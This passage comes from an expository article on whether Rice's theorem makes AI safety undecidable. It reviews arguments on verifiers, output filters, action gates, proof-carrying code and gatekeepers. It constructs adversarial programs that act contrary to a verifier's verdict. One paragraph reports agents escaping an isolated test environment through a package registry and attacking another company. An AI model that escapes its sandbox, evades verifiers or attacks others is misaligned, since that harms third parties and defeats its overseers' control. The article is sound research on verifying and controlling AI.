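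Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising one AGI (artificial general intelligence) with another leads to an endless regress. In his view, an adequate supervisor must be Turing-complete, and he assumes that it too modifies itself, so it needs its own supervisor. But a supervisor can require the system to provide a proof of safety, then check the proof with a simple program that always halts. Such a checker will reject some safe systems, but it can be less powerful than the systems it supervises. Elsewhere he argues that any verifier that finishes can examine only a finite part of a system's behaviour, so it can miss violations outside that part. As with Agarwal's second theorem, this applies to verifiers that test the system but not to those that read its code.

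He says explicitly that his results do not make self-modifying systems unsafe. Pérez-Acle cites a third version of the paper, later than the one discussed here and retitled *Algorithmic unverifiability of safety for fixed and recursively self-improving systems*.

### Intelligence and speed

Fox criticises Alfonseca and colleagues for applying Rice's theorem to properties that depend on more than behaviour. He suggests that intelligence depends partly on speed, and asks readers to imagine a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. If such a machine is not intelligent, then two machines can compute the same function although only one is intelligent, so Rice's theorem does not apply to intelligence in this sense.

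Fox accepts that containment, as Alfonseca and colleagues define it, is extensional and therefore undecidable. His own definition adds that a machine must not leak secrets while it works. A machine that writes a secret on its tape and erases it before giving a harmless answer violates this condition, even though its output reveals nothing. Under his definition, containment also depends on more than the function the machine computes.

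Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not settle these questions, but he concludes too much when he writes that "no version of Rice's theorem" can forbid deciding which machines have all the traits people want. The theorem of Baldan and colleagues covers some properties that involve running time, and a direct reduction can cover others. Let b be an intelligent program, and put these lines before the rest of its code:

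```
input x
if run_for(17, 4, number of digits in x) reports a halt:
    loop forever
```

If program 17 never halts on 4, the new program behaves like b after a short delay. If program 17 halts after 1,000 steps, the new program fails on every input with 1,000 or more digits. Suppose a short delay does not make a program unintelligent, but failing on all long inputs does. Then intelligence is undecidable, even though it depends on speed. This argument requires unlimited input length, so it does not apply to a machine that only has to answer short questions.

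Fox also makes a mistake about quantifiers. To show that a property can be undecidable without being extensional, he considers, for each n, the set of Turing machines that have n states and halt on every input. He assumes that each set is decidable and wrongly infers that a single program decides them all. If the tape alphabet is fixed, there are only finitely many n-state machines up to the names of their states, so a lookup table decides each set, but no single program decides them all. His conclusion is still true, since whether a program ever executes line 7 is undecidable but not extensional.

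### From "undecidable" to "impossible to prevent"

Popular versions of the argument tend to use simpler mathematics and draw stronger conclusions. *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) starts with a hypothetical oracle that determines whether a language model will ever advocate violence in response to a given input. For any Turing machine T and input x, the article describes a language model that simulates T on x, printing a harmless sentence for each step and a sentence advocating violence if T halts. The oracle would therefore decide the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The argument is correct up to this point, provided that the model has unlimited memory.

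The article then concludes that *preventing* language models from advocating violence is impossible. That is a different claim. In the toy language, no algorithm can decide which programs ever output 13, but it is easy to stop any program p from doing so:

```
input x
z := run(p, x)
if z = 13:
    return 0
return z
```

This program never outputs 13, whatever p does. If p never outputs 13 anyway, the program computes the same function as p, and the safeguard only adds running time. The equivalent for a language model is a filter that checks each sentence before anyone sees it. Such a filter has to recognise advocacy of violence, which is difficult in practice, but it only has to judge a finite piece of existing text, not predict whether an arbitrary computation will halt.

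The article is more moderate about what researchers should do. It calls a guarantee of perfect behaviour a straw man that few of them pursue, and recommends reducing risk instead.

*Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much*, a question on an internet forum, is about thought experiments in which one AI agent reads another's source code. The questioner correctly says that no agent can analyse *arbitrary* programs reliably, but infers that an agent cannot even work out from its own code which decision theory it uses. The theorem does not rule this out, because an agent's own code is a single program. Which decision theory an agent uses may also depend on how it reaches its choices and not only on what they are, just as merge sort and insertion sort produce the same output by different steps. One reply points out that `return 0` provably halts although the halting problem is undecidable.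 Another mentions programming languages such as Coq, which accepts only programs that halt.

Four of the six arguments in the table apply a result about all programs to one system, which is the most common mistake in this small sample. "States" means that the source gives the condition explicitly, "meets" means that the argument satisfies it without saying so, and "omits" means that the argument needs the condition but the source neither gives nor satisfies it.

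| Source | Property depends only on behaviour | Both kinds of program occur | Class contains the constructed programs | One exact verifier for all | Unbounded time, memory and inputs | Conclusion is about deciding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alfonseca and colleagues | Not needed for harm; omits for superintelligence | States | States | States, then applies to one machine | States | Omits |
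| Agarwal, on Turing-complete systems | States | States | States | States, then applies to one system | States | Meets |
| Gumbau Mezquita | States | States | States | States, then applies to one system | States | States |
| Fox | States | States | Meets | States | States | Meets |
| *The hard problem of hard alignment* | Not needed | Meets | States | Meets | Omits | Omits |
| *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* | Omits | States | Omits | States, then applies to one agent | Omits | Meets |

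## Arguments that AI systems escape the theorem

An AI system escapes Rice's theorem if one of the theorem's hypotheses fails for it. Several authors claim this for machines that always halt, for systems with a filter on their outputs, or for designs that come with a proof of safety. For each claim, it matters which hypothesis fails and whether that is enough to let anyone verify the system.

### Alignment with a judge function

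In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) first prove that alignment is undecidable and then look for a way to avoid this result. They assume that someone has written down what people want as a program J that always halts. J takes an input i and an output o, and returns 1 if o is an acceptable response to i and 0 if not. It must reject at least one pair and approve at least one output for every input. A system is aligned if J approves its output on every input.

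Their first argument that no verifier can recognise aligned systems is a version of the proof of Rice's theorem from the recursion theorem. An adversarial system runs the verifier on its own code, then behaves contrary to the answer on at least one input. On most inputs it copies an ordinary model, so it refutes the answer "misaligned" only if J also approves all the outputs it copies. A suitable model always exists. On input i, it tries 0, 1, 2 and so on as outputs and returns the first one that J approves.

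Their second argument, a reduction from the halting problem, has a gap. They write that if the simulated machine never halts, the program built from it computes a function without the property. But in that case the program computes the nowhere-defined function. If "aligned" means that J approves every output the program gives, this function is aligned because it has no outputs for J to reject, so the reduction fails.

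For example, suppose J rejects the output 13 and approves all others. A program is then aligned if it never outputs 13, and the standard proof has to put a misaligned program after the simulation. The same change works for any J. Alternatively, one can require an aligned program to give an approved output on every input. The nowhere-defined function is then misaligned, and the proof works as written. This definition suits the article better, since Melo and colleagues want alignment to include a halting requirement. J cannot impose that requirement, because J applies only once the system has produced an output.

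The choice of definition also affects whether a procedure can confirm that programs are misaligned or aligned. Under the first definition, a search through all inputs in parallel eventually identifies every misaligned program. Under the second, no procedure can confirm all the misaligned programs or all the aligned ones. The same limit applies to Pérez-Acle's rule that every input must get an answer.

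The preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), has the same gap and gives the reduction in the same words. But the journal version corrects the first argument, where the preprint's conclusion was that the verifier must be computable instead of uncomputable.

### Halting and fixed-length inputs

The proposed argument relies on the fact that one pass through an ordinary feedforward neural network always halts, because it takes a fixed number of additions, multiplications and simple nonlinear operations. If inputs are L bits long, there are 2^L of them, so a verifier can run the network on each one and give the result to J. The network is aligned if and only if J approves every result, and the procedure always finishes.

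This is correct. Two hypotheses of the undecidability proof fail here, because these networks cannot simulate arbitrary programs and their inputs have a fixed length. But the check is feasible only for very short inputs. With 16 bits it takes 65,536 runs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, and the number of such images has 1,889 digits. Melo and colleagues suggest instead listing the regions on which the network is linear. That helps if J is simple, for example an upper limit on the output. For a more complicated J, knowing that the output is linear on a region is not enough to determine whether J accepts the output everywhere in that region.

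They later claim more broadly that making halting decidable also makes a system's other nontrivial properties decidable, especially alignment. This is false if the inputs can be arbitrarily long. Some programs always halt but return a forbidden value on some input exactly when program 17 halts on 4, so a verifier for such programs would decide the halting problem.

Limiting the inputs is not enough either if programs can still run forever. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) models an agent as a language model that repeatedly requests that a computer run programs and reads the results. Its main example is a "relay" that requests a harmless program p on the user's input x, then requests a dangerous program q if p returns an answer. The relay therefore requests q exactly when p halts on x. If p is a universal interpreter, no algorithm can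 decide which inputs lead to the dangerous request. For inputs shorter than N bits, a table of the right answers exists, but no algorithm can produce that table for every N.

In this example the language model always halts, because it only chooses the next request. The endless computation happens in the tool, so a halting guarantee has to cover the whole loop, including the tools. Franco and Gershenson also prove that, for a single fixed input, no algorithm can decide which agents of this kind are safe.

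Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that stops the agent's loop after a set number of steps. This fixed limit on the entire run makes alignment decidable, although the weaker condition in their general claim does not. If each step, including each step of a tool, reads at most a fixed number of bits, an agent that stops after T steps can read only a limited amount of input, however much is available, so one can test the agent on every input it could read.

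The problem is still hard in practice. Franco and Gershenson prove that deciding safety is PSPACE-complete when context, values and running time are limited, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Melo and colleagues give 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit, but a computer running a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to complete 2^80 steps.

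Melo and colleagues also propose using the system's goals to make it halt. In state s at time t, the system's utility is R(s) − C(t), where the cost C keeps rising until it exceeds every possible reward. If rewards never exceed 100 and the cost is e^(0.1t), utility is negative from t = 47 onwards. This gives the system an incentive to halt, not the mathematical guarantee they describe. A counter outside the system works whatever the system pursues, but the incentive works only if the system really pursues the utility function its designers wrote down. The article itself proves that it is undecidable whether an arbitrary system does what its designers specified.

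### A guarantee for all finite machines

Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. His objection uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as an ordering. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is that the first-order sentences true in every finite structure are not semi-decidable. (First-order sentences combine the relations using words like "and", "not" and "for every object".)

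The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a halting run. The objects stand for moments and tape cells, and the sentence specifies the starting tape, the effect of each step and the arrival at a halting state. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence if and only if the machine halts, because a halting run fits into a finite table. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can confirm this for all machines that never halt.

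Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can decide whether any one finite structure is safe. But he argues that a safety guarantee for an AGI must cover all finite configurations, because the AGI may modify itself into a different configuration.

Suppose a single deployed system runs on a computer with m bits of memory and can rewrite its own code there. That code is part of the m bits, so every version the system could become is already among the computer's 2^m configurations. A search through these configurations that allows for every possible input therefore covers all the self-modifications. The search is no longer sufficient if the system can acquire more memory, so the guarantee depends on preventing that. A system that does acquire more memory can still reach only some configurations, and a proof about it has to cover only those.

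Trakhtenbrot's theorem has the same order of quantifiers as Rice's. It rules out a single procedure for all sentences, but one can still prove that a particular sentence holds in every finite structure. For example, the earlier program starts with y = 1, keeps adding 2 and opens the safe if y reaches 1000. If y is stored in m bits, it wraps around to low numbers after passing 2^m − 1. Since 2^m is even, y stays odd and the safe stays shut. This proof works for every memory size m, so it covers infinitely many finite machines.

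Gumbau Mezquita has a stronger objection, that checking even one finite system may take too long, though he overstates the mathematics. He infers from P ≠ PSPACE that some specifications have no sub-exponential verification procedure, but that assumption rules out only polynomial-time procedures. Melo and colleagues add that checking any computer would take a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. But simulating a computer needs only about twice its memory, and the check is impractical because of the time it takes.

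### Filtering outputs and actions

A more practical proposal in the same article does not verify the model at all. It generalises the safeguard against outputting 13, replacing any output of the model p that J rejects:

```
input x
z := run(p, x)
if J(x, z) = 1:
    return z
return safe_answer(x)
```

Here `safe_answer` tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until J approves one. J approves every output of this program, whatever p does. Melo and colleagues restrict the filter to models that always halt. They need this restriction only if the system must always answer, and a time limit on the second line would serve the same purpose.

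The filter does not contradict any hypothesis of Rice's theorem. It changes the program, so nobody has to find out whether p was aligned. If J approves all of p's outputs, the filtered program computes the same function as p. Suppose "aligned" means that J approves every output. Applying the filter to programs 0, 1, 2 and so on then produces a list that contains only aligned programs, with at least one for every aligned function. So although no procedure can confirm all the aligned programs, a developer can write any aligned function in a form that anyone can recognise as aligned from its text.

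Everything then depends on J, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining J is the main difficulty. They compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained to detect and block harmful outputs of language models, and note that learned methods lack provable guarantees.

For some tasks, the required J does not exist. If the output is a program, J has to judge what that program would do. Franco and Gershenson count a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as some dangerous program, known or unknown. The dangerous programs are then a nontrivial extensional set, so by Rice's theorem no filter can block all of them and allow all others. A filter can still block all the dangerous programs by allowing only programs of some simple, recognisable form, but it will block harmless programs too.

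Another option is to run the program in a sandbox and filter its actions. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates that check each action before it takes effect. Such a gate should stop every violation and never interfere with an agent that follows the rule. Ray proves that a computable gate can do both exactly when every violation happens at some definite point and a program can determine from the actions so far whether the next one would break the rule.

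A daily limit of 100 on transfers to any one recipient meets both conditions. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient, so after transfers of 60 and 30 it blocks a transfer of 20. The rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" fails the first condition. A late confirmation may still come, however long the wait, and the gate cannot retract a payment already sent.

These gates check a finite record of actions without predicting what a program will do, so the halting problem does not arise. They still need reliable answers about each action. For example, a rule against emailing personal data requires something that recognises personal data. If a fallible classifier does this, Ray's guarantee becomes statistical, and calibrating the classifier on ordinary messages is not enough to protect against an attacker who rewords messages.

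### Designs that come with a proof

Developers do not have to deploy arbitrary programs. They can choose a design that they can prove safe and reject the others. This argument is logically sound, because Rice's theorem applies only when one verifier must judge every program. But it helps only if someone can find a design that is both provably safe and useful.

Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a finite set of components that are provably aligned and combining them only by operations that preserve alignment. They show how this works for halting, where each layer of a network takes a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. They do not supply similar operations for alignment in general, and running aligned components in sequence may not preserve alignment. Suppose J approves an output if it exceeds the input by at most 10. A program that adds 10 is aligned,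 but two such programs in sequence add 20, which J rejects. Franco and Gershenson likewise conclude that agents that are safe individually may be unsafe as a group.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out an influential version of the proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They want powerful AI to consist of proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would run only such code. Developing it has four steps: discovering the algorithms, writing the specification, generating the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Even an untrusted AI could do most of this work, because a simple program can check the proof. One existing proof checker has only 300 lines. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, but not the proof.

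Tegmark and Omohundro expected neural networks to learn how to do a task and other tools to turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code. The deployed program would generally not be a neural network, because a network's workings seemed too messy to verify. The proposal therefore offers no direct way to certify an existing language model.

They also argue that a system without a safety proof must be unsafe. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof must have some way to fail.

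For a fully specified machine with m bits of memory, the conclusion is correct and does not depend on Gödel's theorem. If the machine is safe, a list of all the configurations it can reach proves it. But that list can have up to 2^m entries, and there may be no shorter proof, so failing to find a proof is weak evidence of a flaw.

The argument fails without a memory limit. SEEKER, the program that searches for its own safety certificate, never opens the safe if the proof system is sound, but the system contains no proof of this. The completeness theorem gives only a nonstandard model in which SEEKER opens the safe. Such a model satisfies the axioms but contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. In it, SEEKER opens the safe after a number of steps that is one of these extra numbers, so no attacker could make this happen on a real computer.

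In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro considered generating the code and proving it correct the two hardest steps. AI has since become much better at finding proofs. Kang and Kim describe a catalogue of 719 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI produced with an unreleased model and published in October 2026. Many have formal versions in Lean. These are results in mathematics, not safety proofs for AI systems, but they make it less likely that finding proofs will be the main obstacle. Writing the specification and describing the real system remain difficult.

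### What a safety proof has to cover

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification, so the specification has to express what people want. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specifications, beginning with narrow requirements. One example, which they consider easy to formalise, is that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Even this requirement is incomplete, since an intruder with stolen credentials does not violate it. They also think such requirements are worth working on before anyone can formalise "don't harm humans".

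The proof also needs a model of the hardware and the environment. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss attacks such as hiding a capacitor in a chip, which opens a backdoor once a rare instruction has charged it enough. A proof that assumes the chip follows its published design is still valid but does not apply to that chip. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists formal models of how AI systems affect their environment as a research goal, but notes that they are still hard to construct. It adds that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out more generally that a proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories.

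An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to model an environment. Kang and Kim recount that OpenAI was running agents in an isolated test environment with production safeguards switched off. The agents got out through the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A proof of isolation that assumed the registry was secure would not have prevented this, because the proof would have had to cover the registry's actual code. Kang and Kim regard a proof that no exploit exists as the only way to assure safety, but they add that even such a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere.

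Finally, the proof must cover the system as deployed. If developers update the code or the system modifies itself, the old proof may no longer apply. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that an operating system could check each program's proof once and remember the result, so a modified program would need a new check. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system under this scheme cannot take safe actions whose proofs exceed the permitted complexity.

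The related paper *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) contains a theorem that any fixed sound verifier fails to certify compliant cases above some complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that produces the case. The theorem cannot hold for every policy, because if the policy is only that the output must not be 13, a one-line check certifies every compliant case, however complex. Where the theorem does apply, the paper recommends evidence specific to each case instead of a universal verifier, which is also the idea behind proof-carrying code.

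### Admitting some programs instead of classifying all

A verifier that misses some safe programs may still admit every program that its users need. Pérez-Acle makes this precise in his Theorem 4. Let P be the set of programs that a gatekeeper may admit, O the set that it must admit and A the set that it does admit. The gatekeeper does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A gatekeeper that always answers exists exactly when some decidable set A satisfies this condition. If the gatekeeper may never answer for some programs, a semi-decidable A is enough. This holds because the set of programs that a working gatekeeper admits is such an A, and conversely a gatekeeper can run the procedure for A. Rice's theorem and its version for visible actions are obstacles when O = P, since A must then equal P.

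For example, let P contain the programs that never open the safe. Suppose that a company needs only programs made from assignment, arithmetic, `if`, `repeat` and `return`, and let O be the set of those programs. The gatekeeper can admit every program whose text does not contain `open_safe`. This rule is decidable and admits everything in O. It also admits nothing outside P, provided that `run` skips any `open_safe` instruction in a program it simulates. Here is how the rule treats four programs:

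| Program | Must admit (O) | Admits (A) | Safe (P) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `return x*x` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HALF, which uses `while` | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add 2 to y = 1 until y is 1000, then open the safe | No | No | Yes |
| Open the safe, then return 0 | No | No | No |

The gatekeeper wrongly classifies the third program as unsafe, but it is not required to accept every safe program. If the company later needs the program, the program's author can submit the proof that y is always odd. A gatekeeper that also accepts programs with valid proofs still always gives an answer, because checking a proof always finishes.

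The theorem does not help if the obligations are too broad. Pérez-Acle considers requests that users mark as mandatory or optional. If the mandatory requests include every safe program, no gatekeeper can satisfy them all, even though infinitely many other requests are optional. If no requests are mandatory, a gatekeeper that rejects everything meets the condition. Such a gatekeeper is safe but useless, as is a filter that always returns the same harmless answer, so someone has to specify what the system must be able to do as well as what it must not do.

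Simple rules can exclude a large share of safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the rule "contains no forbidden operation" on every deterministic model with three, four or five states. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. A rule designed for programs that people actually write may do much better than this one did on every possible tiny machine. One checker already in use, the eBPF verifier, admits extensions to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove them safe.

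Pérez-Acle also advises rule writers to choose requirements that a program meets by doing something observable. For example, "calls the audit program on input 0 before writing anything" is semi-decidable, because one can run the program on 0 and wait for the call. "Never opens the safe" is not semi-decidable. Making the call does not make the program safe, since it can still open the safe afterwards.
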